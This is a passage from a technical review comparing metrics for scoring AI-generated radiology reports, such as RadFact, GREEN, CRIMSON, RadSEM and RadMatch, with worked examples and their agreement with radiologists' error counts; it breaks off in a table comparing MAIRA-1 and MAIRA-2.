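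Unlike RadFact, RadRef ignores side, severity and change over time. It couldn't tell the small effusions on both sides in the example draft from the radiologist's left-sided one, and it can't detect an invented comparison.

Schwartz and colleagues contrast their method with one that Mahmood and colleagues published in 2025, which checks a report's phrases against the image. Because that approach evaluates only the findings that the generated report states, it could replace logical precision but not logical recall.

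### Flagging what the model is unsure of

Another approach uses only the report generator. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, have the model write ten more reports for the same image and check how consistently its original findings recur. This assumes that the model will repeat findings it has a basis for more consistently than findings it guesses.

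For each sentence, RadGraph extracts the body parts and observations with their labels, such as present or absent. The sentence's uncertainty is the share of these items missing from an extra report, averaged over all the extra reports. If a sentence has four items, and five of the ten extra reports contain all four while the other five contain two, its uncertainty is 0.25. For a whole report, Wang and colleagues compare the original with each extra report using GREEN, the metric that counts matching findings and errors.

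With the RaDialog model, discarding the most uncertain fifth of the reports raised the average GREEN score of the rest by 10%. It also reduced the share of reports that referred to earlier examinations, whereas discarding reports at random did not. The most uncertain sentence in a report was also the least precise in 82.9% of cases. But Wang and colleagues measured precision against the reference reports, so this test has the same limitations as RadFact, and a flagged sentence may be a true finding that the radiologist left out.

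Consistency is less useful for deciding which sentences can safely go unchecked. The least uncertain sentence was the most precise one in only 59.1% of cases, which Wang and colleagues attribute to hallucinations that the model repeats with confidence. The method also did badly on pneumothorax. The correlation between uncertainty and the GREEN score was −0.53 across all reports, but only −0.08 for reports on patients with a pneumothorax. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen too few examples, since pneumothoraces made up only about 1% of the positive cases in its training data.

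## Partly right statements and the seriousness of errors

A generated statement can be mostly right and still fail strict entailment. RadFact's developers give the example of a draft that correctly reports a pneumothorax but leaves out that it has improved. They acknowledge that RadFact penalizes such partial errors, doesn't distinguish trivial errors from dangerous ones, and misses contradictions within a single report.

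In the example pair, the missing "mildly" and the unsupported nodule each make one statement fail. Adding "mildly" alone would raise F1 from 0.31 to 0.44, while removing the nodule alone would raise it only to 0.33, even though the nodule is the more serious error.

Other metrics give credit for partly right statements or extra weight to serious errors. Unlike plain entailment, these metrics require someone to decide what matters to the patient.

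### Separating significant errors from the rest

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, have a language model compare the two reports, count the findings that match and sort the draft's errors into six categories:

- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison that the reference report doesn't make
- a missing comparison that describes a change since an earlier examination

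In each category, the model counts clinically significant errors, which could change a decision about the patient's care, separately from insignificant ones. Only the significant errors affect the score:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

If no findings match, the score is 0. A plausible count for the example draft is three matched findings (the left effusion, the enlarged heart and the absent pneumothorax) and three significant errors (the right effusion, the nodule and the missing opacity). That gives 3/6, or 0.5. The missing "mildly" would probably count as an insignificant error and not lower the score. If the model classified the missing increase in the effusion as a significant error, the score would be 3/7, or 0.43.

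GPT-4 originally made these judgments. Ostmeier and colleagues trained a small open model on GPT-4's analyses of 100,000 pairs of reports so that hospitals could run the metric without sending reports to an outside company. Which errors the metric counts as significant therefore depends largely on GPT-4's judgments. The split between significant and insignificant errors is also coarse, since a missed pneumothorax and a missed nodule each count as one significant error.

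### Weighting findings by clinical importance

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) defined four levels for *CRIMSON* with the help of chest radiologists. The metric gives each abnormal finding a weight.

| Weight | Level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | urgent | tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air compresses the heart and lungs |
| 0.5 | changes the patient's care but is not urgent | nodule, moderate effusion, consolidation |
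| 0.25 | worth recording but needs no action | an extra rib in the neck, a correctly placed tube |
| 0 | expected or benign | degenerative changes in the spine |

The weight can depend on the patient's age and the reason for the examination. Calcium in the wall of the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may have a weight of 0.5 in a 25-year-old, because it is unusual at that age.

When both reports contain a finding, the language model checks it for eight kinds of error: location, severity, shape, measurement, certainty, change over time, and reading too much or too little into the finding. Each significant error adds 0.5 to a penalty E, and negligible errors add nothing. A matched finding of weight w then earns partial credit:

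credit = w × w / (w + E)

The score is the total credit minus the weight of the false findings, divided by the weight of all findings in the reference report:

CRIMSON = (credit − false findings) / reference findings

A perfect report scores 1, and a normal template scores 0 unless the reference report is also normal, in which case it scores 1. When the false findings outweigh the credit by A, the score becomes −A/(1 + A), so it never falls below −1.

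Suppose the effusion, the opacity and the nodule in the example each have a weight of 0.5, and the enlarged heart has a weight of 0.25. The effusion gets half credit, 0.25, because the draft puts it on the wrong side, and the enlarged heart gets its full 0.25. The nodule subtracts 0.5, so the score is (0.5 − 0.5)/1.25 = 0. Under these assumptions, the draft scores no higher than a normal template.

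Oddly, under the partial-credit formula, a finding of weight 0.5 loses half its credit for one significant error, but an urgent finding loses only a third. A tension pneumothorax reported on the wrong side would still earn 0.67, although a doctor who trusted the draft might treat the wrong lung. Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit because naming the right abnormality directs the radiologist's attention to it. This defense is reasonable as long as a radiologist checks every draft.

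### Partial credit for missing detail

RadSEM, the metric by Yang and colleagues, gives partial credit without ranking abnormalities by importance. A language model links statements from the two reports that describe the same finding. Each link starts with a credit of 1, which fixed factors then reduce:

- The credit falls to a third if one statement is broader than the other, as with "left lung nodule" and "left upper-lobe pulmonary nodule". It falls to a ninth if both the place and the abnormality differ in this way.
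- If the statements share only some details, such as size, severity or certainty, the credit is multiplied by 0.75. If they share none, the factor is 0.5.

A statement can have several links, but they can't earn it more than one unit of credit in total.

The model must not match two statements that can't both be true, however similar they look, so "effusion" and "no effusion" both stay unmatched and receive no credit. Yang and colleagues tested RadSEM on 599 reports, each with one rewrite that kept the meaning and one that reversed it. RadSEM scored the faithful rewrite higher in 597 cases.

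In the example, RadSEM splits the bilateral effusion by side. The left effusion matches fully and the heart matches at 0.5, because the draft lacks "mildly". The opacity, the right effusion and the nodule remain unmatched:

abnormal F1 = 2 × 1.5 / (2 × 1.5 + 3) = 0.50

The statement that there is no pneumothorax matches, but the statement that the bones are intact doesn't, so the F1 for normal statements is 0.67. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the final score is 0.52.

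Missing detail lowers the score much less when every statement has a match. A report whose only abnormal finding gets one-third credit for its match still scores 0.83 for abnormal findings. RadSEM also weights all abnormalities equally, so missing a worn spinal joint lowers the score as much as missing a pneumothorax.

### Grading each difference

RadMatch, by Corbière and colleagues, combines a check of details with levels of urgency. It works in three stages:

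1. **Extraction.** A language model lists the findings in each report and assigns each one a tier. *Critical* findings need attention within minutes and *urgent* ones within hours or days. *Notable* findings need follow-up, further tests or treatment, and *routine* ones need none of these.
2. **Matching.** The model groups findings from the two reports that concern the same thing. A group can contain several findings from each report.
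3. **Grading.** Fixed rules and the model compare ten attributes of each match: status (normal or abnormal), location, side, extent, grade, appearance, diagnosis, certainty, change over time and measurements. A difference is major if it would change the patient's care and minor otherwise.

The prompt gives detailed guidance for the third stage. For example, leaving out "mild" is a minor error, but leaving out "marked" is a major one. Each match or unmatched finding then receives one of five verdicts:

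- **Correct**: there is no difference.
- **Partial**: there are only minor differences.
- **Incorrect**: there is a major difference, the draft reverses the finding, or it hedges a critical one.
- **Missing**: the finding is only in the reference report.
- **Spurious**: the finding is only in the draft.

Unlike RadSEM, RadMatch matches opposite statements. It groups "moderate pulmonary edema" with "no pulmonary edema" and counts one error, rather than both an omission and an unsupported finding.

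The main score is the number of significant errors in the draft:

sER = Σ 1[tier(e) is critical, urgent or notable]

The sum covers all errors e, and the bracket is 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Each error takes the highest tier among the findings involved. If the reference report includes an urgent edema and the draft includes "no pulmonary edema", the error is urgent, even though the draft's finding would be routine by itself.

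If a draft contradicts itself, with one statement that agrees with the reference report and another that conflicts with it, RadMatch records an error for the second. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) reserves its highest severity level, also called "critical", for contradictions within a report, because they can severely undermine a clinician's trust in it. Under that definition, missing a tension pneumothorax would be less severe than mentioning a structure that the report had earlier described as absent.

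### RadMatch on the example pair

This table applies RadMatch's published rules to the example by hand. It is an illustration, and the software might decide some cases differently.

| Finding | Verdict | Tier | Significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion: left and increased (R1), bilateral (G1) | incorrect | notable | yes |
| Left basilar opacity (R2) | missing | at least notable | yes |
| Heart: mildly enlarged (R3), enlarged (G2) | partial | notable | no |
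| No pneumothorax (R4, G4) | correct | routine | no |
| Nodule (G3) | spurious | notable | yes |
| Intact bones (G5) | spurious, but harmless because normal | routine | no |

The draft has three significant errors. RadMatch also computes precision and recall on significant findings, and both are 1/3 because the heart finding is the only one of three that the draft gets right. RadFact's precision was 0.40 and its recall 0.25. RadMatch's precision is lower because the draft gets no credit for reporting that there is no pneumothorax, and its recall is higher because omitting "mildly" no longer makes the heart finding count as missed.

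The next table shows how two corrections to the draft would affect each score, using the assumptions above.

| Score | Original draft | "Mildly" added | Nodule removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadFact F1 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| GREEN | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| CRIMSON | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| RadSEM | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| RadMatch, significant errors | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only RadFact rewards adding "mildly" more than removing the nodule. The other four favor removing the nodule, but by very different amounts.

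RadMatch doesn't give fractions of a point, so a partial match adds no error and an incorrect match counts as much as an omission. In the example, the draft would still have three errors if it had placed the effusion only on the left, because failing to mention that an effusion has grown is a major error. Counting this omission is harsh on a model that never received the earlier X-ray. But when Corbière and colleagues tested CT models without earlier scans, they found that ignoring such errors lowered the count by at most 0.11 significant errors per report.

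### Radiologists disagree about severity

All of these methods except RadSEM depend on judgments of clinical importance, and radiologists agree less on importance than on whether there is an error. Corbière and colleagues measured this on 100 CT reports of the chest or abdomen. A language model rewrote each report three times and inserted up to seven errors per version, all intended to be clinically significant. Two radiologists independently compared each version with the original, without knowing which errors the model had inserted.

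The radiologists' counts of all errors agreed with a Kendall's tau of 0.69, but their counts of significant errors agreed at only 0.40. Part of the gap may be because they found an average of 2.64 errors per report but only 0.77 significant ones, so a single disagreement matters more. Of the 1,582 errors they recorded, they rated 29% as significant, and they considered 71% of the hallucinated findings insignificant. An added finding is often benign, such as a simple cyst.

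Radiologists' agreement on errors in chest X-ray reports varies between datasets. Baharoon and colleagues had three radiologists annotate the 200 draft reports in RadPref, and the radiologists' agreement was 0.89 on all errors and 0.77 on significant ones. The six radiologists who annotated another dataset, ReXVal, differed more. Ostmeier and colleagues found that any two of them differed by an average of 0.83 significant errors per report, which is large compared with the average count of 1.17 that Corbière and colleagues give.

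Radiologists still disagree when they rate the whole report. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists assigned generated reports to risk categories and chose the same category in 55% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30, or 0.45 with partial credit for nearby categories.

GPT-5.2, the model behind CRIMSON, agreed with individual radiologists on the severity level of 75% to 82% of the errors that both had found and put in the same category. Most disagreements were between neighboring levels.

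### An audit of RadMatch's decisions

RadMatch stores every match, grade and verdict, so a radiologist can check each one. Corbière and colleagues had three radiologists do this for 60 pairs of reports, 20 each. The radiologists confirmed 98.5% of the matching decisions and agreed that 93.6% of the errors RadMatch reported were errors of some kind.

The radiologists were less convinced by the severity ratings. Of RadMatch's 100 significant errors, they kept 75, downgraded 21 to insignificant and rejected 4. They also upgraded 10 errors it had rated insignificant and added 3 it had missed. The corrected total was 88, only 12 below RadMatch's, but the radiologists had changed 38 individual decisions. Most of the significant errors they downgraded or rejected came from abdominal CT scans, where they kept 43 of 61, compared with 32 of 39 elsewhere.

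These confirmation rates are probably somewhat too high, because the radiologists saw RadMatch's decision before making their own, and accepting a plausible match is easier than finding a better one. For severity, there may also be some error in the other direction. Only one radiologist reviewed each pair, and given how often radiologists disagree, another might have kept some of the 25 ratings that the first one changed.

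### The case for plain entailment

Plain entailment doesn't rely on a list of error types, which can leave out common ones. For example, GREEN has no category for misplaced certainty, such as turning "may represent pneumonia" into "pneumonia". In the CT test, mistakes about certainty made up 14% of the errors the radiologists recorded, second only to hallucinated findings. An entailment judge can catch this error without a special rule, as long as the splitter keeps the hedge.

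Detailed rules can also conflict, even when they are based on the same guideline, as CRIMSON's and RadMatch's are on one from 2017. Suppose the radiologist measured a lung nodule at 7 mm and the draft gives 5 mm. CRIMSON treats the difference as negligible because it is no more than 4 mm. RadMatch counts it as a major error on a CT scan because the two sizes fall on opposite sides of the 6 mm threshold for follow-up. Such rules also need adapting to each type of scan. Baharoon and colleagues wrote CRIMSON's rules for chest X-rays, and RadMatch needs new worked examples for each new body region or type of scan.

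The verdicts are also easier to check. Anyone with both reports can see whether the draft leaves out "mildly" when it calls the heart enlarged. A radiologist has to judge whether that omission would change the patient's treatment, and a second radiologist might disagree.

But giving every statement the same weight is also a judgment about importance, and in the example it makes one missing adverb count for more than a nodule. A better compromise is to record the agreements and differences first, then rate their severity separately. RadMatch's records allow this, and Corbière and colleagues report the count of all errors alongside the count of significant ones. The separate steps don't seem to make the count more accurate, since the same language model's counts agreed with radiologists about as well when it was asked directly for the number of significant errors. Their advantage is that a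 radiologist who disagrees with a severity rating can change it without repeating the comparison.

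## How well the scores agree with radiologists

Researchers usually test a metric by having radiologists count the errors in a set of reports, scoring the same reports with the metric, and comparing the two rankings. Most papers give the result as Kendall's tau, which is based on how the metric and the radiologists order every possible pair of reports. Tau is the number of pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

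Here is an example with three reports:

| Report | Errors a radiologist counted | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.70 |
| B | 3 | 0.40 |
| C | 4 | 0.50 |

Report A has fewer errors than B and a higher F1, so the two rankings agree on that pair. They also agree on A and C. They disagree on B and C, because B has fewer errors than C but a lower F1. Tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

Without ties, tau converts into the share of pairs that the metric orders correctly. A tau of 0.57 means about 79% and a tau of 0.15 means about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

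Error counts are small whole numbers, so ties are common. The papers in this section use a version of Kendall's tau called tau-b, which partly corrects for ties by adjusting the denominator. If the radiologist had counted three errors in both B and C, the metric would have ordered the two remaining pairs correctly, but tau-b would be only 2/√(2 × 3), or 0.82. A metric that gives every report a different score therefore can't reach 1 on these tests.

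### Five sets of reports with counted errors

The table describes the five test sets. "Candidates" are the reports that the radiologists and the metrics assess.

| Test set | Reference reports | Candidates | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 50 chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR | 200 real reports on other patients, four per reference | six radiologists |
| RadEvalX | 100 chest X-ray reports from IU-Xray | 100 drafts by one model, M2Tr | two radiologists, who agreed on each count |
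| RadEvalExpert | 208 chest X-ray reports from three collections | 624 drafts by three models, one of them MAIRA-2 | board-certified radiologists |
| RadPref | 100 chest X-ray reports | 200 reports, two per reference | three chest radiologists |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 100 CT reports of the chest or abdomen | 300 rewritten copies with inserted errors, three per reference | two of four radiologists for each |

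In all five sets, the readers separated clinically significant errors from the rest, so a score can be compared with either the total number of errors or the number of significant ones.

The candidates in ReXVal, the standard test, are radiologists' reports on other patients, not model output. Schwartz and colleagues explain that each was retrieved because it scored highly against the reference under one of four older metrics. These reports are fluent and internally consistent, and their errors aren't necessarily the ones a model would make. They aren't especially bad reports, though. By RadMatch's count, they conveyed 42% of the critical and urgent findings in their references, while the model-written drafts in RadEvalExpert conveyed only 20%. The comparison is rough because the two sets have different references.

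RadEvalX has one draft per examination, so it can't show whether a metric scores the better of two drafts for the same patient higher. Its 100 drafts contain only 78 different texts. Xu and colleagues built RadEvalExpert with three drafts for each reference. It covers 148 findings sections and 60 impressions. Its error categories include poor grammar, which an entailment check is not meant to catch.

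For RadPref, the three radiologists also rated each candidate from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (clinically equivalent to the reference). Baharoon and colleagues describe the candidates as a random mixture of drafts by MedGemma, reports on other patients and reports edited by a language model. But Corbière and colleagues found that every pair in the released data contains a MedGemma draft and a report written by a GPT model. If one model's reports are usually better, a metric could do well by identifying which model wrote each report.

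MetricEval-BodyCT is the CT set by Corbière and colleagues used in the previous section to measure disagreement over severity. The three copies of each report share a style and are about the same length, so they differ only in content. The drawback is that the errors are artificial.

### RadFact's record

The next table gives Kendall's tau for RadFact and five alternatives, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Higher values are better. The word after each test set's name shows whether the target was all errors or only significant ones.

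| Test set | RadFact | GREEN | CRIMSON | Jev | DeBERTa | RadMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all | 0.57 (0.43–0.68) | 0.63 (0.56–0.69) | 0.65 (0.56–0.72) | – | – | 0.79 (0.73–0.84) |
| RadPref, significant | 0.53 (0.46–0.60) | 0.51 (0.44–0.58) | 0.52 (0.44–0.59) | – | – | 0.63 (0.56–0.70) |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant | 0.23 (0.17–0.29) | 0.16 (0.09–0.23) | 0.35 (0.29–0.40) | – | – | 0.45 (0.40–0.50) |
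| RadEvalExpert, significant | 0.23 (0.15–0.30) | 0.18 (0.12–0.25) | 0.23 (0.15–0.30) | 0.35 (0.29–0.41) | 0.28 (0.21–0.34) | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) |
| RadEvalX, all | 0.48 (0.36–0.58) | 0.45 (0.33–0.56) | – | 0.57 (0.47–0.66) | 0.34 (0.21–0.46) | 0.58 (0.47–0.68) |
| 200 pairs from RadEvalExpert, all | 0.15 (0.02–0.28) | – | – | 0.32 (0.22–0.42) | 0.29 (0.20–0.39) | 0.45 (0.35–0.55) |

Except for those for Jev and DeBERTa, the figures in the first four rows come from Corbière and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in RadFact, GPT-5.2 in CRIMSON and the open model Gemma 4 31B in RadMatch. All the other figures come from Huang and colleagues, who ran RadFact and RadMatch with Qwen3.8-27B. GREEN uses its own small model. Neither team ran RadFact with Llama 3 70B, the judge it was published with.

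RadFact does about as well as GREEN and CRIMSON on the chest X-ray sets, and worse than RadMatch on every set. On RadPref, it scores highest among the older metrics, but it leads CRIMSON by only 0.01, and GREEN is ahead when the target is all errors (0.62 against 0.61). On RadEvalX, the intervals are too wide to separate RadFact from Jev. For significant errors on that set, RadFact reaches 0.40, compared with 0.49 for RadMatch and 0.35 for both Jev and GREEN.

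Huang and colleagues, who were testing a competing method, also found RadMatch ahead on RadEvalExpert. Their result is more independent than that of Corbière and colleagues, who developed RadMatch. Huang and colleagues may have understated RadMatch's lead, because they ran it at a temperature of 1. When they repeated the test on 50 pairs, lowering the temperature to 0 raised RadMatch's average tau from 0.40 to 0.47.

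Radiologists' agreement with each other gives a sense of how closely a score could agree with them. It is 0.81 on ReXVal, 0.77 for significant errors on RadPref and 0.40 for significant errors on MetricEval-BodyCT. RadMatch reaches 0.45 on the last of these, but that doesn't mean it judges significance better than a radiologist. When two radiologists use different thresholds for significance and don't apply them very consistently, a consistent score can agree with each of them more than they agree with each other.

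### Longer reports contain more errors

A report with twenty findings has more chances for error than a report with four. A metric that only counts findings can therefore rank reports roughly as radiologists do without detecting any errors.

Schwartz and colleagues found that the length of the ReXVal reports alone has a correlation of 0.55 with the radiologists' error counts. Corbière and colleagues counted the words in each candidate report and got 0.59, slightly more than RadFact's 0.57. On RadEvalExpert, the word count had a correlation of 0.24, about the same as RadFact and CRIMSON. Huang and colleagues used the total number of findings in the candidate and reference reports, without checking whether any matched, and got 0.29 on RadEvalX and 0.26 on RadEvalExpert.

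These baselines make RadFact's tau of 0.57 on ReXVal weak evidence that it measures anything other than length, although they don't show that it does measure length. Better evidence comes from comparing only candidates for the same X-ray, which holds the reference report and the difficulty of the case fixed. Schwartz and colleagues did this for ReXVal, counting false findings and omissions. RadFact ordered 72.6% of the pairs correctly, GREEN 73.9% and CRIMSON 76.9%, so all three detect errors. BLEU ordered 45.1% correctly, which is no better than guessing. When they mixed candidates for different X-rays, BLEU rose to a respectable 70.7%, and every metric that uses a reference report gained at least seven points.

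Comparing drafts for the same examination also narrows the gaps between newer metrics. On RadEvalExpert, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON falls from 0.29 when Corbière and colleagues rank all 624 drafts together to 0.10 within examinations. Much of RadMatch's advantage therefore comes from separating examinations that produce many errors from those that produce few. The smaller figure is more relevant to someone choosing between two report generators, because both will write about the same patients.

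Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison with a simpler statistic, the share of same-examination pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered wrongly. Jev scored 0.21 and the finding count 0.10. They ran RadMatch on a part of RadEvalExpert with only 69 such pairs. On those pairs, Jev scored 0.25 and RadMatch 0.04, but the interval for the difference includes zero.

MetricEval-BodyCT avoids the problem because the copies of each report are about the same length, and word count reaches only 0.02. For all errors, RadFact gets 0.36, well above GREEN's 0.16 but below CRIMSON's 0.44 and RadMatch's 0.53. The two readers agree at 0.69. They didn't know how many errors had been inserted in each copy, and a ranking by that number agrees with their counts at 0.70.

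### Why adding up errors beats a ratio

Report size also explains a strange result in the last row of the main table. Huang and colleagues got a tau of 0.32 for a version of Jev on those 200 pairs when they added up the probabilities of a discrepancy, but only 0.11 when they turned the verdicts from the same run into an F1. DeBERTa dropped just as far, from 0.29 to 0.08.

An invented example shows how this happens:

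| | Short reports | Long reports |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in each report | 4 | 20 |
| Unsupported statements | 1 | 2 |
| Omissions | 1 | 2 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Errors in total | 2 | 4 |

The long draft has a better F1 score, because 90% of its statements are supported and it covers 90% of the reference report, but it also contains more errors. A radiologist who counts errors will find more in the long draft too, so the error count agrees with the radiologist and F1 doesn't, even though the judge made no mistakes in either case.

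RadFact's 0.15 is for its F1, so the fair comparison is with the 0.11 for Jev's F1 on the same reports. RadFact's last place in that row seems to come mostly from the F1 formula rather than from poor verdicts.

Baharoon and colleagues saw the same effect on ReXVal. They split the candidates into four groups by the metric used to retrieve them. GREEN's usual score, a ratio, agreed with the number of significant errors at 0.62–0.70, depending on the group. When they instead added up the errors GREEN found, agreement rose to 0.71–0.80. The same change raised agreement for their own metric, CRIMSON, from 0.61–0.71 to 0.72–0.74, and weighting the errors by severity raised it to 0.77–0.80. Since RadMatch is a count, some of its lead over RadFact in the main table must come from counting.

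The advantage did not hold on RadEvalX, where Jev's sum and its F1 were nearly equal when all errors were counted (0.58 and 0.56), and the F1 was higher when only significant errors were counted (0.43 against 0.34).

Agreement also depends on what the radiologists were asked to do. On RadPref, RadMatch predicts the number of errors much better than CRIMSON, by 0.24 for all errors. But the radiologists also rated the overall quality of each report. When Corbière and colleagues used the difference in rating between two reports on the same examination as the target, RadMatch and CRIMSON were level at 0.64. A high tau with error counts is therefore a good reason to use a metric to estimate how many corrections a draft needs, but a much weaker reason to use it to choose the better of two drafts.

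### False findings and omissions

A single tau also doesn't show whether a metric detects invented findings, missing ones or both. Schwartz and colleagues measured the two separately in two tests. The first is the comparison of ReXVal candidates for the same X-ray, and the second uses the 100 model-written drafts from their two-reader study, half by MAIRA-2 and half by another chest X-ray model, LLaVA-Rad. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each metric ordered correctly, where 50% is chance. The two figures in the last two columns are for the first and second reader.

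| Metric | ReXVal, false findings | ReXVal, omissions | Model drafts, false findings | Model drafts, omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadFact | 76.9 | 55.8 | 57.6 / 58.0 | 60.6 / 57.0 |
| GREEN | 71.4 | 68.5 | 51.6 / 58.7 | 61.0 / 53.4 |
| CRIMSON | 77.7 | 68.7 | 75.8 / 76.0 | 63.1 / 49.2 |
| RadRef | 69.8 | 70.2 | 50.1 / 51.9 | 64.1 / 53.0 |
| The other reader | – | – | 71.0 / 57.5 | 65.6 / 62.7 |

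On ReXVal, RadFact agrees with radiologists about false findings nearly as well as CRIMSON does, but its agreement about omissions can't be distinguished from chance. One likely reason is that RadFact's recall falls when a generated report leaves out normal findings, and a radiologist counting omissions would probably ignore most of those.

On the model-written drafts, RadFact's result for false findings falls to about 58%, which is also indistinguishable from chance. This is the more worrying number, since detecting invented findings in generated reports is what people want the metric for. Three differences between the tests could explain the drop:

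- The second test compares drafts for different X-rays, so report size can interfere.
- Its readers judged each draft against the X-ray itself, so a true finding that the reference report lacks was not an error for them, though it is for RadFact.
- The readers were told to ignore comparisons with earlier examinations and boilerplate sentences, both of which RadFact checks.

CRIMSON stayed at 76% under the same conditions, so comparing drafts with a reference report can work here. CRIMSON scores only abnormal findings, while RadFact gives normal statements equal weight, which seems the most likely reason it did worse. A version of RadFact restricted to positive findings, like the one for CT, might do better, but Schwartz and colleagues didn't test one.

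CRIMSON predicted each reader's ranking better than the other reader did, partly because of ties. A pair counts as half right when the predictor gives both drafts the same score, and a reader who finds no false findings in most drafts will produce many such pairs. Real disagreement between the readers, evident in the 57.5%, also contributed.

RadFact has a separate fraction for each kind of error, but these tests compare one RadFact score with both kinds. None of the five papers reports the obvious test, which would compare logical precision with the number of false findings and logical recall with the number of omissions.

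#### Which errors the test sets contain

A metric can agree well with radiologists on some test sets even if it detects almost no hallucinated findings. Corbière and colleagues recalculated RadMatch's agreement using only the missed findings, then only the unsupported ones. They measured agreement against significant errors for RadEvalExpert and against all errors for the other test sets.

| Test set | Both | Missed findings only | Unsupported findings only |
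|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| RadPref | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| RadEvalExpert | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

On all three chest X-ray sets, counting only omissions gives most of the agreement with radiologists. A metric that ignored hallucinations could reach 0.73 on ReXVal, more than RadFact, GREEN or CRIMSON achieved. On the CT set, counting only hallucinations gives more agreement than counting only omissions, because 57% of the errors its readers recorded are hallucinated findings and only 9% are omissions.

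The older metrics also agree better with radiologists on omissions than on false findings. Xu and colleagues compared drafts for the same examination in RadEvalExpert. Agreement with the number of significant omissions was 0.50 for CheXbert's labels and 0.51 for SRR-BERT, a newer labelling model with 55 categories. For false findings, the highest agreement among their metrics was GREEN's 0.08, with an interval that includes zero. Corbière and colleagues later tested newer metrics on this set by much the same procedure, and RadMatch reached 0.41 on false findings and CRIMSON 0.36.

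On MetricEval-BodyCT, RadFact's score agrees with the number of hallucinated findings at a tau of 0.22, compared with 0.63 for RadMatch, 0.44 for CRIMSON and 0.82 between the two readers. RadFact is slightly ahead of the other scores for omissions, but its tau is 0.18. It also has the highest tau for wrong severity, location and measurement, though none is above 0.22. CT reports are long, so a single wrong statement barely changes a ratio, and a score for the whole report is a poor measure of any one kind of error.

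### Does splitting the report help?

RadMatch's separate steps don't seem to make its count more accurate. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with Gemma 4 31B and compared it with a single question asking the same model how many clinically significant errors the draft contained.

| Test set | One direct question | RadMatch |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all errors | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| RadEvalExpert, significant errors | 0.56 | 0.52 |
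| RadPref, all errors | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, all errors | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The direct question does about as well in four rows and clearly better in the fifth.

RadMatch's separate steps make it clearer what its error count measures. On MetricEval-BodyCT, the model asked to count significant errors without those steps reported an average of 2.40 per report, which was closer to the radiologists' average for all errors (2.64) than for significant ones (0.77). Its count agreed about as well with the number of insignificant errors (0.46) as with the number of significant ones (0.42). RadMatch's count of significant errors averaged 1.15, and its agreement was 0.45 with significant errors but only 0.17 with insignificant ones.

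Using whole sentences instead of single findings also made little difference to Jev. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, it lowered tau by 0.014 on RadEvalX and 0.015 on RadEvalExpert, and both intervals include zero. But the RadEvalX interval runs from −0.086 to 0.057, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible on that dataset.

Splitting can also introduce errors. Corbière and colleagues had a language model look for the cause of RadMatch's 20 largest disagreements with the ReXVal radiologists. In 11 cases, RadMatch had counted too many significant errors. In four of these, it had split one clinical judgment into several findings and counted an error for each. In another five, it had treated a difference as important when the radiologists had not.

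Asking more questions about each statement didn't help either. The full version of Jev uses seven questions per statement, including whether the statement is negated, how certain it is and how much the finding matters. Using only the question of whether the reference report supports the statement changed tau by less than 0.01 on both sets and cut the model's input text by more than 40%. Weighting discrepancies by the model's estimate of their importance lowered agreement with all errors on RadEvalX by 0.13. It raised agreement with significant errors from 0.34 to 0.40, but that gain could be due to chance.

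### Choosing the judge

The choice of judge affects agreement with radiologists more than the way reports are split into statements, at least when one of the candidate judges is weak. Huang and colleagues tested Jev and DeBERTa with the same statements and formula. Jev's tau was higher by 0.24 on RadEvalX and by 0.08 on RadEvalExpert, although the two had been almost equal on inserted errors.

The choice of judge has little effect on how well RadMatch agrees with radiologists, as long as the judge is a capable language model. Corbière and colleagues tested eight judges. Six, including the open models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B and the commercial models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored within 0.03 of each other on each of the three chest X-ray sets. A seventh scored slightly lower on ReXVal. The eighth, MedGemma 1.5 4B, is a much smaller model and did badly, scoring 0.38 on RadEvalExpert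 and 0.17 on MetricEval-BodyCT. It often failed to produce a valid list of matches.

Judges can rank reports similarly but count different numbers of errors. On ReXVal, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 4 31B both reached a tau of 0.79, but GPT-4.1 found an average of 1.62 errors per report and Gemma found 1.46. On MetricEval-BodyCT, the averages were 2.91 and 2.18. Kendall's tau depends only on order, so it can't reveal this difference. If one team scores its report generator with GPT-4.1 and another uses Gemma, the second generator could appear to make a quarter fewer errors on CT without being any better.

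## Comparing report generators, and raising a score without better reports

Entailment scores are easiest to interpret when two models write reports for the same examinations and the same judge checks both. Bannur and colleagues could compare MAIRA-2 with its predecessor, MAIRA-1, this way because they had MAIRA-1's reports for the MIMIC-CXR test set. For three competing models, they had only the published scores, which did not include RadFact. The table gives their results, along with a chest CT result from Wald and colleagues.

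| Report generator | Test reports | Judge | Logical precision | Logical recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-1 | MIMIC-CXR | Llama 3 70B | 48.3 | 47.2 |
| MAIRA-2 | MIMIC-CXR | Llama 3 70B | 52.9 | 48.2 |
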